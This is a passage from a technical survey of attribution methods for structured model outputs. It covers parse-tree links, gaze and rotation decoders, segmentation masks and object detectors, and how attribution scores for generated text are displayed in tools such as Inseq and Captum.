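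When the model writes the sentence out again, the generated prefix is also part of its input. By the time it labels "Manchester United", the name appears in both the prompt and the model's own copy. Credit assigned to the copy doesn't explain the role of the source text, for the reason Nguyen gives. One can hold the copy fixed and assign credit only to the source words, but then deleting a source word leaves its copy in place, which may hide the effect. Deleting both measures the word's total effect.

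*A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition* (2025) points out that every entity extracted from a medical note must correspond to wording in the note, so one can check it there. This check catches invented names and is worth building into any display, but it doesn't explain why the model gave an entity a particular type.

Some of the tagger's tools no longer apply. Exact marginals aren't available for free text because adding up the probabilities of every possible answer isn't feasible, but one can sample several answers and count how often each entity appears. Segment influence is also impractical because, according to Jain and colleagues, computing the conditional loss of one generated token requires recomputing the probability of the rest of the text for every token in the vocabulary.

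Small models may also fail to give an answer that software can read. Chaganti found that, on articles of about 4,000 characters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters failed to complete its list in 27% of cases, even though the software allowed only tokens that fitted the format. Raising the limit from 1,200 to 4,000 tokens reduced this only to 25%, while a model with 4 billion parameters always finished. When software restricts tokens this way, an attribution should use the probabilities after the restriction, because the format may have ruled out the token that originally had the highest probability.

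## Explaining parse trees, poses and image masks

Readers usually want to know why one link in a parse tree goes where it does, especially when a different choice would change the sentence's meaning. They seldom need an explanation of the whole tree.

### One disputed link

In "I saw the man with the telescope", the word "with" can attach to "saw" (I used the telescope) or to "man" (he was carrying it). A graph-based parser gives every possible link a score and searches for the tree with the highest total. Suppose it scores "saw" at 2.1 as the head of "with", and "man" at 1.7. The natural target score is the difference, which is a contrastive target with "man" as the foil. Replacing "telescope" with "beard" then shows how much the noun mattered (all the scores are invented):

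| Last word | "saw" as head | "man" as head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| telescope | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| beard | 1.2 | 2.3 | −1.1 |

The difference falls by 1.5 and changes sign, so the parser now attaches "with" to "man". The score of "saw" fell by 0.9 and the score of "man" rose by 0.6, so looking only at "saw" would miss part of the change. The result also depends on the replacement noun, so it helps to try several. "Binoculars", for example, would probably change little, because people see with binoculars too.

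Subtracting two link scores works here because every other link in the sentence can stay the same. In other cases, a new head would create a loop. For example, "saw" can't depend on "man" while "man" depends on "saw". The target should then be the total score of the best legal tree with one link minus that of the best legal tree with the other.

The annotation scheme determines which link to explain. In the scheme used above, the disputed link joins "with" to its head. In Universal Dependencies, a newer scheme, "telescope" attaches to "saw" or "man", and "with" attaches to "telescope". Deleting "telescope" would then delete the disputed link, so one has to replace the word instead.

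### The attachment experiment

Yin and colleagues tested attribution methods on this kind of ambiguity. They used 100 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with hand-checked parses. Their parser was a simplified version of the graph-based DeepBiaffine, which found the right head for 95.1% of words. They attributed the log-probability of the link between the preposition and its predicted head. If only two heads are plausible, this log-probability rises and falls with the difference between their scores, so attributing either quantity should rank the words in much the same way.

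They used two tests. The first deletes the 10%, 20% and 30% of words that a method ranks highest and measures how far the parser's score falls. A good ranking should cause a large fall. The second keeps these words and searches for the smallest change to their embeddings that alters the parser's prediction. If the ranking is good, a small change should be enough.

| Method | Fall after deletion (higher is better) | Change needed (lower is better) |
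|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.051 | 10.93 |
| Gradient times input | 0.152 | 5.26 |
| Gradient norm | 0.156 | 3.37 |
| VaPGD | 0.157 | 3.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.190 | 4.32 |
| Occlusion | 0.194 | 4.67 |
| LIME | 0.195 | 4.53 |

VaPGD, Yin and colleagues' own method, moves the word embeddings in several small steps that each lower the parser's score, then ranks words by how far their embeddings moved. All the methods clearly beat random scores, but the best method differs between the two tests. Occlusion and LIME, which work by removing words, do best when the test also removes words. VaPGD does best in the second test, which uses the same kind of search as VaPGD does, though its lead over the plain gradient norm is tiny.

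The second test suits parsing better, because deletion disturbs the rest of the tree. The similarity between the old and new parser outputs was 0.79 to 0.82 after deletion, compared with 0.95 or 0.96 after small changes to the embeddings. The deletions were also mild, because Yin and colleagues altered only the word embeddings and left the part-of-speech information in place. The parser therefore still received the information that there was a noun where "telescope" had been.

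Yin and colleagues also checked where each method ranked the noun after the preposition, such as "telescope". Gradient norm and VaPGD ranked it near the top most often. The researchers treat this noun as a stand-in for the true explanation because, they argue, a parser must rely on it. That claim seems too strong, because "of" nearly always attaches to the noun before it, whatever comes next. A parser could therefore choose the attachment in many sentences without using the later noun, and a faithful map would then rank that noun low. Replacing the noun in each sentence, as with "beard", would show in which sentences the parser depends on it.

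### Ambiguity that a single tree hides

A parser normally returns one tree, even when it gives another almost the same probability. *Monte Carlo Syntax Marginals for Exploring and Using Dependency Parses* (Keith, Blodgett and O'Connor, 2018) shows how to recover the alternatives from a transition-based parser. Such a parser processes a sentence one action at a time, such as reading the next word or linking two words, and computes a probability for every possible action. Ordinary parsing takes the most probable action at each step. Keith and colleagues instead pick each action at random according to its probability until they have a complete tree, and they repeat this 100 times. The share of trees that contain a link estimates the link's marginal probability.

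For a sentence like the telescope example, the ordinary parse showed only that the telescope was used for seeing. In the samples, that link had a probability of 0.72 and the link to "man" had 0.28. With 100 samples, these estimates have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell which reading is more probable but too large for the second decimal place to be reliable.

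The samples also show how ambiguous a whole sentence is. "In Ramadi, there was a big demonstration" produced the same tree 98 times out of 100. A sentence about US troops clashing with guerrillas produced 40 different trees, the most common one 33 times. A third sentence, which contained "wheel - chair" and "F - 16 - launched bomb", produced 98 different trees. Among short sentences with high entropy, Keith and colleagues found that 7% involved uncertainty about a hyphen and another 7% about an "s" that could mark a plural or a possessive. This information is useful to developers, and a list of final trees would not reveal it.

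Entropy estimated this way from 100 samples can't exceed the natural logarithm of 100, which is 4.61. The estimate for the third sentence was 4.58, so its true entropy could be much higher.

Choosing the most probable head for each word separately raised the share of correct labelled links from 80.8% to 81.4%, but the chosen links don't always form a tree. Tags chosen separately can also be inconsistent, as the "Manchester United" example showed. The samples helped more with longer chains of links, raising the F1 score for chains of three from 50.6% to 55.0%. Links that appeared in all 100 samples were correct 96.9% of the time, but they made up only about a third of the correct links.

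As with tags, separate marginals can't show whether two links occur together, but counting the trees that contain both can. Keith and colleagues searched news reports for people killed by police, using a rule that required a word for killing with the police as its agent and a person's name as its object. Some real victims matched the rule in only one of 100 trees, so the ordinary parse would probably have missed them.

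The probabilities were somewhat too high in the middle of the range, where links with an average estimate of about 60% were correct 52.8% of the time. These results come from a parser that was already old in 2018, and a more accurate one may show less ambiguity.

The marginals also provide a target for attribution. In the telescope example, the log-ratio of the two readings is $\ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94$, and one can mask a word and sample again to see how this ratio changes. But with 100 samples before and after, the change in the probability has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so small effects need many more samples. Graph-based parsers that score each link separately don't need sampling, because the matrix-tree theorem gives their exact link marginals.

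### Inputs that act through another output

SOInter, the method that Seyyedsalehi and colleagues designed for structured outputs, addresses inputs that influence one output variable by way of another. One of their test functions shows how this can happen. A system has four inputs and two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, which can each be 0 or 1. It chooses the pair with the lowest energy, a number that is low when the outputs fit the inputs and each other:

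$$E = (x_1 y_1 + x_4)(1 - y_2) + \big(x_2(1 - y_1) + x_3\big)\,y_2.$$

No term in this formula multiplies $x_4$ by $y_1$. Now set $x_1 = x_2 = -1$ and $x_3 = 0.5$, and raise $x_4$ from 0 to 1:

| $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Energy with $x_4 = 0$ | Energy with $x_4 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lowest energy moves from the second row to the third, so $y_1$ changes from 1 to 0. This happens because $x_4$ changes $y_2$, which determines whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ controls $y_1$. If we hold $y_2$ at 0, $y_1$ stays at 1 in both columns and $x_4$ appears irrelevant.

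SOInter trains a neural network, the interpreter, to pick a fixed number of important inputs for one output variable:

1. Train a second network to imitate the model's energy, so that the model's own answer has the lowest energy for each input.
2. Let the interpreter pick its inputs, set all the others to zero, and run the model again.
3. Put the target variable's original value back into the new answer. If the target has changed, this should raise the energy, and the rise is the interpreter's penalty.
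4. Update both networks and repeat.

The method needs the energy network because it treats the model as a black box and has no access to its gradients. The network also accounts for the other outputs, since the energy depends on how well the target's value fits with them.

Seyyedsalehi and colleagues compared SOInter with LIME, KernelSHAP (another method that fits a simple model to altered inputs) and L2X, which also trains a network to select inputs. On two artificial functions with 5 to 20 inputs, of which four mattered, SOInter was the most accurate overall. They attribute this to the other methods ignoring the remaining outputs. But LIME and KernelSHAP run the complete model on each altered input, so they can also capture the effect of $x_4$ on $y_1$. The advantage may therefore come from how SOInter trains its interpreter. The models being explained were also energy-based networks, which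 SOInter's own energy network is well suited to imitate, and other kinds of model might be harder.

The evidence from real data is weaker. For a model that assigns up to 159 tags to a text, the top words for the tag "games" included "games", "learning", "design" and "video". The list for "graph" began with "observations", "serum" and "acids", with "nodes" and "graphs" further down. For a model that separates horses from their background in 24-by-24-pixel images, the selected inputs lay near the target pixel. Those locations look sensible, but their closeness to the target doesn't test whether the model used those inputs.

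SOInter returns a set of inputs without a size or sign for each effect, and it doesn't show which effects are indirect. When the model lets us fix some outputs, we can find the indirect effects by changing an input twice, as in the table above. Changing it with the other outputs free gives the total effect, and changing it with them fixed gives the direct effect.

### Outputs that pass through a fixed decoder

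When a model predicts a direction or a rotation, its network outputs raw numbers that a fixed formula converts into the prediction. A gaze model, for example, outputs a vector of three numbers, and the formula divides the vector by its length to get a direction. Doubling all three numbers leaves the direction unchanged, so an input that affects only the length can't affect the predicted gaze. Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, point out that attribution methods usually explain the raw numbers and can therefore give such inputs credit.

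Let $z$ be the raw output and $p = z/\lVert z \rVert$ the predicted direction. If an input changes $z$ by a small amount $dz$, the quotient rule gives

$$dp = \frac{dz}{\lVert z \rVert} - \frac{z\,(z \cdot dz)}{\lVert z \rVert^3} = \frac{1}{\lVert z \rVert}\big(dz - p\,(p \cdot dz)\big).$$

The term $p\,(p \cdot dz)$ is the part of the change that points along $p$ and only alters the length. Subtracting it is a projection that leaves the part perpendicular to $p$, which turns the prediction.

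In two dimensions, the vector $z = (3, 4)$ has length 5 and direction $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. If one image patch changes $z$ by $(0.6, 0.8)$ and another by $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the first only lengthens the vector, while the second turns it by about 11 degrees. Using the sum of the raw coordinates as the target, which is common, gives the first patch a score of 1.4 and the second −0.2. The patch with no effect on the prediction therefore gets a score seven times as large in magnitude. After projection, the first patch scores zero.

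#### Blind points

Choosing a single number that doesn't depend on the length of $z$ does not fully avoid the problem. Zaqy and Bent prove that, for every length of $z$, any fixed, smooth target has at least two points where its gradient shows no effect of turning $z$. The target must have a highest and a lowest value among all vectors of that length, and at those points a small turn in any direction leaves it almost unchanged, just as a small step at the top of a hill barely changes the height.

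For the coordinate sum in two dimensions, the blind points are the direction halfway between the axes and its opposite. At either point, an input can rotate the prediction and still get a score of zero. The problem fades gradually, and ten degrees from a blind point the sum still has only 17% of its maximum sensitivity to rotation.

On a circle, the gradient of the angle works at every point. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to zero and so isn't smooth all the way round. On a sphere, Zaqy and Bent compute a separate map for each raw coordinate instead of choosing one number. At every location, they project the resulting vector of scores and use the projected vector's length as the attribution. This takes three backward passes for gaze and loses the sign. To answer a specific question, such as why the model predicted a gaze further to the left,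 one can instead score only the movement in that direction.

Integrated Gradients must apply the correction at every step of its path. In an example from Zaqy and Bent, one input controls the angle and the other controls only the length. Projecting once, at the end of the path, gives the length input a score of −2.56, while integrating the gradient of the angle gives it zero.

#### How much the correction matters

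To measure the error, Zaqy and Bent built images in which one half determined the direction and the other half only the length. Separate parts of the network processed the two halves, so any credit on the length half was wrong. They used Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal feature maps into a heatmap, with weights based on the size of the raw outputs' gradients. It placed 72% of the credit on the length half for directions in space, about 50% for angles and about 25% for rotations. With the projection, almost all the credit fell on the correct half.

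These figures are probably close to the worst case, because the two halves shared no computation. When one network processed both halves, projected and unprojected Grad-CAM maps differed by less than one percentage point. Zaqy and Bent also varied the sharing within one design, using plain gradients. As sharing increased, the gap between the two versions shrank from 63 to 40 percentage points but remained large over the range they tested.

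On real images, nobody knows which pixels should get credit, so they deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the prediction moved. For gaze, they trained the same network five times and tested it on 2,996 images of one person. Deleting the top 10% of pixels moved the prediction by 6.50 degrees when projected Grad-CAM ranked the pixels and 4.52 degrees when the coordinate sum did, a gain of 44%. These networks already fixed the length of their output, so the gain came from avoiding the blind points. The gain disappeared once they had deleted most of the image. Occlusion, which they tried on one trained network, did better than projected Grad-CAM at every stage of deletion.

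To predict the orientation of objects such as cars and chairs, the network output six numbers, which a formula converted into a rotation. The prediction moved by 63.0 degrees, averaged over deletions of 10% to 90% of the pixels, when the attribution kept every way the rotation could change, and by 48.9 degrees when it used the coordinate sum. A third target, the sum of the entries of the final rotation matrix, ignores everything the formula discards, but it also misses some relevant changes in the rotation, and the prediction moved by only 49.2 degrees.

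The results were mixed for a model that estimates the time of day from a photograph of a plant. Time is circular, so the researchers measured the distance from 23:50 to 00:10 as 20 minutes. The table shows the average movement in hours for four networks, each trained once:

| | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | EfficientNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, coordinate sum | 2.10 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
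| Grad-CAM, projected | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.94 | 0.73 |
| LayerCAM, coordinate sum | 5.06 | 4.45 | 3.53 | 0.75 |
| LayerCAM, projected | 5.24 | 4.53 | 4.33 | 1.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, raw output | 6.16 | 7.06 | 6.34 | 8.43 |
| Integrated Gradients, angle | 6.16 | 7.07 | 6.36 | 8.39 |

The projection helped Grad-CAM on two networks and hurt it on the other two. It helped on all four with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately, but the projected version also treated negative gradients differently, which may explain some of the gain. For Integrated Gradients, the choice of target made almost no difference. Switching from Grad-CAM to Integrated Gradients mattered much more than correcting the target. The correction still changes what a score means, and it is a sensible default whenever the formula discards something.

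### Masks: adding up the pixels

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for instance as road, sky or tree. It has a logit for each pixel and class, so an explanation needs a way to turn many logits into one target. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, add up the logits of one class $c$ over a chosen set of pixels $M$, and use the sum in Grad-CAM:

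$$S = \sum_{(i,j) \in M} y^c_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Here $A^k$ is one of the network's internal feature maps, with $N$ locations, and $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the target over that map. Seg-Grad-CAM can explain a single pixel, one object or the whole image. When the target was the class "sky" over all pixels of a street scene, the explanation heatmap was brightest on a tree. This is plausible, because the edge of a tree can help to show where the sky begins.

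In this formula, the set $M$ influences only the weights $\alpha_k$, while the feature maps cover the whole image. A heatmap for a small region, such as a single pixel, can therefore highlight places too far away for the network to have used them for that region. Vinogradova and colleagues also found that the heatmap increasingly resembled the predicted mask in layers near the output, so the reader learns little about the evidence for that mask.

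Recent applications still use sums or averages of this kind, but over different pixels. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) sums the logits inside the predicted mask. This works for a polyp the model found, but a missed polyp has no predicted mask, so the sum has to use the true outline instead. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) averages the logits over the entire output, on the grounds that this retains the most information. When the object is small, most of that information is about the rest of the image. A crack tip that covers 20 pixels of a 256-by-256 image supplies only 0.03% of the terms in the average.

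Even inside a mask, the easy pixels can dominate the explanation. Suppose a mask has 1,000 pixels and a doctor doubts 50 of them along one edge. Explaining a sum over all 1,000 mainly shows why the middle of the polyp looks like a polyp. To explain the edge, $M$ should contain only the 50 doubtful pixels, and the target should be their polyp logits minus their background logits.

#### Newer methods for masks

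Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence. Suppose a feature map has a value of 2 on both the left and the right of an image, with a gradient of 1 on the left and −1 on the right. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives this map zero weight. Multiplying each value by the gradient at its own location gives 2 on the left and −2 on the right, which preserves the evidence on the left. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) makes this change to Seg-Grad-CAM and calls the result Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM. Seg-XRes-CAM (2023) also weights each location separately.

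Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, use the average probability of the class inside the region as the target. Unlike a sum of logits, it stays between 0 and 1 and allows comparisons between regions of different sizes. Their method, Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA), combines a map from Seg-XRes-CAM, $A_g$, with an occlusion map, $A_r$, which they compute by masking one square of a grid at a time:

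$$A = 0.65\,A_g\,(1 + 0.35\,A_r) + 0.35\,A_r.$$

Pixels that score highly in both maps get a bonus, but the gradients still dominate. A pixel with a gradient score of 0.8 gets 0.52 even if masking it had no effect, while a pixel with the highest possible occlusion score and no gradient gets 0.35.

In the main test, Sakib and colleagues replaced the top 20% of pixels inside the region with an average value and measured how far the target fell. On two image collections, DEA beat Seg-XRes-CAM in all 17 runs and Seg-Grad-CAM in all 15 for which they had a comparison. The occlusion map alone did better still, but the test favors it because both measure how the target falls after masking. Occlusion was less stable when the researchers slightly altered the image, and both it and DEA were much slower than the gradient methods.

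Their second measure, leakage, is harder to accept. It penalises a map if masking its highest-scored pixels outside the region changes the target. But if masking a tree changes the probability of sky, the model used the tree, and a faithful map should show it. Leakage is a useful warning when a model is supposed to ignore the background, but it shouldn't count against the explanation method.

### Boxes: finding the same object again

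An object detector returns labeled boxes. Each candidate box has a position, a probability for each class and often an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object. Occlusion is difficult to apply to detectors because masking part of the image can move a box or replace it with several others, so no single number still represents the original detection.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solve this by measuring how closely any box in the masked image resembles the original. Their method, D-RISE, works as follows:

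1. Create several thousand random masks, usually 5,000, that each hide about half of the image.
2. Run the detector on every masked image.
3. Compare each resulting box $d_j$ with the original detection $d_t$: $$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \times \cos(P_t, P_j) \times O_j.$$
4. Give the mask the highest similarity that any box achieved.
5. Add up the masks, weighted by these similarities, so that pixels that were visible when the detection survived become bright.

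IoU (intersection over union) is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The cosine compares their class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the objectness of the new box. Suppose a masked image of a dog yields two boxes. The first has an IoU of 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, which multiply to a similarity of 0.50. The second has values of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.29. The mask's weight is the larger similarity, 0.50.

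A user can draw the original box by hand around an object the detector missed, to see which parts of the image favour detecting it. Petsiuk and colleagues also found that detectors relied on things outside the box, such as ski poles when detecting skis and a tap when detecting a sink. Explaining every detection in one image took about 70 seconds with one detector and 170 seconds with another on an NVIDIA Tesla V100 graphics card.

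Because the three factors are multiplied, a mask that halves the overlap gets the same weight as one that halves the objectness, so the resulting map doesn't show why a detection got worse. Recording each factor separately for the best-matching box would give one map each for position, class and objectness from the same runs.

The cosine also changes little when confidence falls. Suppose the probability of "dog" drops from 1 to 0.6 and the other 0.4 spreads evenly over 40 classes. The cosine between the old and new probabilities is still 0.99. *BSED* (2023) therefore compares the detections only on the predicted class. It also replaces the random-mask average with Shapley values, which average the effect of revealing each part of the image over the possible orders of revealing the parts.

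Other adaptations use only part of the detection. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) applies D-RISE to the detector YOLOv8 using only position and objectness. BODEM, a newer masking method, needs only box coordinates. According to the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), BODEM's maps are more accurate and stable than those of D-RISE. But without class probabilities, neither approach can explain why the detector chose a label. If masking the dog's head made the detector call it a cat without moving the box, the maps wouldn't show the change.

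## Choosing a display for attribution scores

A heatmap for an image can lie on top of the image itself. Generated text is harder to draw, because every output word has its own score for every input word. The mistranslation that Sarti and colleagues describe, where "The teacher loses her job" became "De leraar verliest zijn baan", is short enough to show in full. Each row holds the scores for one Dutch word, and the last four columns are Dutch words the model had already written:

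| | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | – | – | – | – |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | – | – | – |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | – | – |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | – |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

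These scores measure only the size of a word's influence, so they don't show whether it made the Dutch word more or less likely. Each row adds up to between 0.57 and 0.86, and the rest probably belongs to special tokens that the table leaves out, such as the end-of-sentence marker.

### One translation in four layouts

The simplest layout prints the prompt and the answer as ordinary text. When the reader clicks an output word, the software colours the earlier words by their scores. Clicking "zijn" (his) would colour "her" most strongly, then "verliest", then "leraar" (male teacher).

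Because the text stays readable, the reader can also look at what surrounds a highlight. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that contains sample dish recommendations. The model recommends quiche to someone who can't eat eggs. Selecting that sentence highlights one line in a sample about onion soup, where the prompt correctly notes that the customer dislikes onions. The mistake is in the next line, which recommends the soup anyway. A developer reading the text would probably notice this mistake, which a grid of numbers would not have helped them find.

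This layout works for prompts of thousands of tokens, though the reader may have to scroll to find the coloured part. It is poor for searching, since checking every token of a 100-token answer takes 100 clicks. A reader who never clicks "zijn" won't find out about "leraar". Readers can also easily forget that the colours explain only the selected word, not the whole answer.

A full matrix shows patterns across words. In four of the five rows above, the Dutch word's English counterpart has the highest score, such as "job" for "baan". The exception is "De", which means "the" but scores highest for "her". The labels limit how many tokens fit on a screen. At 20 pixels per column, a screen 1,920 pixels wide holds 96 tokens, or roughly half that if every cell contains a number.

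The empty cells of a matrix stand for words the model hadn't yet generated when it made the prediction, but readers may mistake them for zeros. The English words' total falls from 0.57 for "De" to 0.45 for "baan". Part of this fall may occur only because later rows divide the credit among more words, but readers may conclude that the model gradually stopped using the source.

Arcs connect input words to output words with lines whose thickness represents the score. They show changes in word order well. When "the black dog" becomes "le chien noir", for example, the arcs for the noun and the adjective cross. But even the 35 scores in the table would produce too many lines to follow, so the software has to leave out the weak ones. A cut-off of 0.15 keeps nine arcs but removes the one from "leraar" to "zijn", which is the best clue to why the model chose the masculine pronoun. Lowering the cut-off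 to 0.13 restores it. A missing arc looks like no influence, when it only means that the score is below the cut-off. Arcs therefore work best for a sentence or two.

A pruned graph draws each word or sentence once, including the intermediate text, and keeps only the strongest links. It can show a route such as "teacher" to "leraar" to "zijn", even though the direct score of "teacher" for "zijn" is 0.03. In a matrix, the reader has to find the two cells in different rows and connect them. Graphs are therefore most useful for long answers whose conclusion depends on earlier steps.

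Pruning can also remove the interesting link. If the software keeps only the two strongest links into each word, it keeps the links from "her" and "verliest" to "zijn" but drops the one from "leraar". The graph also needs large units, such as sentences, to stay readable. With 10 prompt sentences and 6 answer sentences there are 75 possible links, and keeping two per answer sentence leaves 12. The same rule for 100 answer tokens leaves 200, which is too many to follow. As with CAGE's scores, a readable path doesn't necessarily show the model's line of reasoning.

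*TokenScope* (2026), a tool for code-writing models, offers an alternative to drawing the whole graph. When the user selects a token, a sidebar lists the tokens it attended to and the later tokens that attended to it. These lists use attention weights, so they need the same caution as any attention-based explanation, but they could use attribution scores instead.

### From subwords to sentences

Most displays of long text need units larger than tokens. The first step is to put split words back together. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a tokenizer splits "Explanation" into "Expl" and "anation", and each piece gets one score per embedding dimension. The software has to combine the scores across both pieces and dimensions, and the order can matter. If the pieces have the vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 4), adding the vectors first gives (0, 4), which has a length of 4. Measuring the lengths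 first gives 3 and 5, which add up to 8. If the software adds all the scores instead of measuring lengths, the order makes no difference.

The next step saves much more space. If a 200-token prompt has 10 sentences and a 100-token answer has 6, grouping by sentence reduces the matrix from 20,000 cells to 60, each of which summarises 333 scores on average. The rule for summarising them can change which sentence looks most important. Suppose four prompt sentences have these scores for one part of the answer (the numbers are invented):

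| Sentence | Token scores | Sum | Average | Largest, ignoring sign | Sum, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 tokens at 0.02 | **0.80** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| B | One at 0.60, nine at 0 | 0.60 | 0.06 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| C | Five at 0.08 | 0.40 | **0.08** | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| D | One at 0.50, one at −0.50, eight at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | **1.00** |

Each rule ranks a different sentence first. The sum again favours the long sentence, A, and the average hides the decisive word in B. Both give D a score of zero, although it contains two of the three most influential words.

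The sum seems the best default for methods with signed scores that satisfy completeness, because the cells in each row still add up to the total change in the target score. Showing the positive and negative parts separately would reveal that D contains +0.50 and −0.50. The case for summing gradient norms is weaker. They can't cancel because they are never negative, but their sums grow large in long sentences, and there is no meaningful total to preserve.

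Colouring whole sentences gives longer ones a second advantage. A's sum is only a third larger than B's, but its colour covers four times as many words. Tenney and colleagues, whose tool adds up token scores, acknowledge that long segments can look more important than their scores imply, but report that this didn't seem to be a major problem in the examples they tried. The tool can also switch to showing separate tokens.

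Another approach is to score whole sentences first and split only the important ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do this for summaries, splitting up to three high-scoring sentences into phrases of at most ten words. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *CafGa* that this can miss important words in a sentence whose overall score is low. For example, if removing all of sentence D causes no net change, the software never splits it, and the reader never sees its two opposing words.

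CafGa instead lets the user choose the segments. In Boyle and colleagues' example, GPT-4o-mini correctly declines to recommend a restaurant to a customer who avoids raw meat. At sentence level, the highest scores go to the sentence about the restaurant's only dish, steak tartare, and the sentence about the customer's dislike. These scores don't show whether the model used the fact that there was no other dish. When the user separates phrases such as "signature and only dish", those phrases also get high scores, and the tool's measure of how well the ranking predicts the effects of removing text rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

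Because the segments are adjustable, a user can keep changing them until the map matches what they expected. Boyle and colleagues display the fidelity measure partly to guard against this. That helps, but it's still better to choose the segments for a reason that doesn't depend on the scores.

### What the colours compare

Many displays scale the colours in each row so that the highest score is darkest. Suppose three prompt words have scores of 3.0, 1.5 and 0.3 for one output token, and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.002 for another. Both rows get the same colours, although the prompt hardly affected the second token. The same happens in clickable text if the software rescales the colours after every click.

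The Dutch example has a milder version of this problem. With row scaling, "her" would be as dark for "De" as "loses" is for "verliest", though their scores are 0.15 and 0.25. The 0.15 is also barely higher than the other scores in its row. A shared scale for the whole matrix fixes this, but one very large score can then make all the other rows look blank. If the software scales each row separately, a bar or number beside each row should show its total.

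Start and template tokens cause a similar problem within a row. If the start token scores 0.90 and the most important word scores 0.09, that word gets a tenth of the full colour. Leaving the start token out of the scale gives the word the full colour, although its score hasn't changed. A fair display would leave such tokens out of the scale and print their share next to the text, so that readers know how much of the credit the colours leave out.

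Signed scores need two colours that meet at a neutral zero. In an example from Miglani and colleagues, a prompt asks a model to classify an enthusiastic film review and includes four labelled sample reviews. The answer is "Positive", and all four samples have negative scores, meaning that they made this answer less likely than a prompt without samples did. The most negative score, −0.28, belongs to "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", which is labelled "Positive". If the colour showed only the size of the scores, this sample would look like the main reason for the answer.

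The colours for positive and negative scores should also use the same scale. If the largest positive score is 0.8 and the most negative is −0.2, scaling each colour separately would make the two scores look equally strong.

### What current tools draw

Inseq and Captum are programming libraries that have already come up. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, present a newer library, and Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, describe a web application for people who aren't specialists. Their default displays answer different questions:

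| Tool | Default display | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Inseq | Matrix with generated tokens as columns | Which earlier tokens influenced each generated token? |
| Captum | Heatmap with answer tokens as rows | Which parts of the prompt influenced the most likely answer? |
| Interpreto | Text with one selectable output token | Which earlier words influenced the logit of this token? |
| ELIA | Inseq matrix with a written explanation | Which tokens influenced the generated text, in plain language? |

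Captum's matrix has a row for each answer token, so scaling by row gives every answer token the same maximum colour. Inseq's has a row for each input token, so the same scaling would give every input token the same maximum colour and hide which inputs mattered most overall.

The same Inseq command can score different parts of the text depending on the model. According to Inseq's getting-started guide, for a model with a separate encoder for the source text, such as a translation model, the command scores only the source unless the user also requests the prefix (the output generated so far). For models that continue a single text, as most current language models do, the scores always cover everything before the token, including the model's own words. Users who want an explanation limited to the prompt have to set that up explicitly.

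Inseq *v0.6.0* added a command that finds which context words a generated token depends on. In the release's example, GPT-2 generates "to the hospital", and the command traces "hospital" to "sick" in the context. Gitpedia, a site that copies project descriptions, lists version 0.7.0 (February 2026) as the latest, with interactive visualisations and new ways to combine scores.

In version 0.7 (2023), described by Miglani and colleagues, Captum's interface for language models gives users the most control over the input units. With methods that alter the prompt, users can treat "Palm Coast" and "FL" as one feature, for example, to avoid unnatural prompts that put a city in the wrong state. For gradient methods, Captum returns one score per token. Users can also replace the default target with another number, such as the entropy of the model's predictions.

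Interpreto's attribution methods work on text classifiers and on language models that continue a text, so they don't cover the kind of translation model in the Dutch example. By default, they score words and use the logit as the target, though users can choose log-probabilities instead. In Poché and colleagues' example, the selected output word is "models", and the output word just before it, "language", has the highest score. This is a correct answer to the local next-token question, but it gives no information about the prompt.

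Poché and colleagues' comparison of libraries lists Inseq as having no control over unit size, but Sarti and colleagues describe Inseq functions that combine subwords into words and could extend to sentences. Such tables are worth verifying before choosing a tool.

#### Letting a model describe the heatmap

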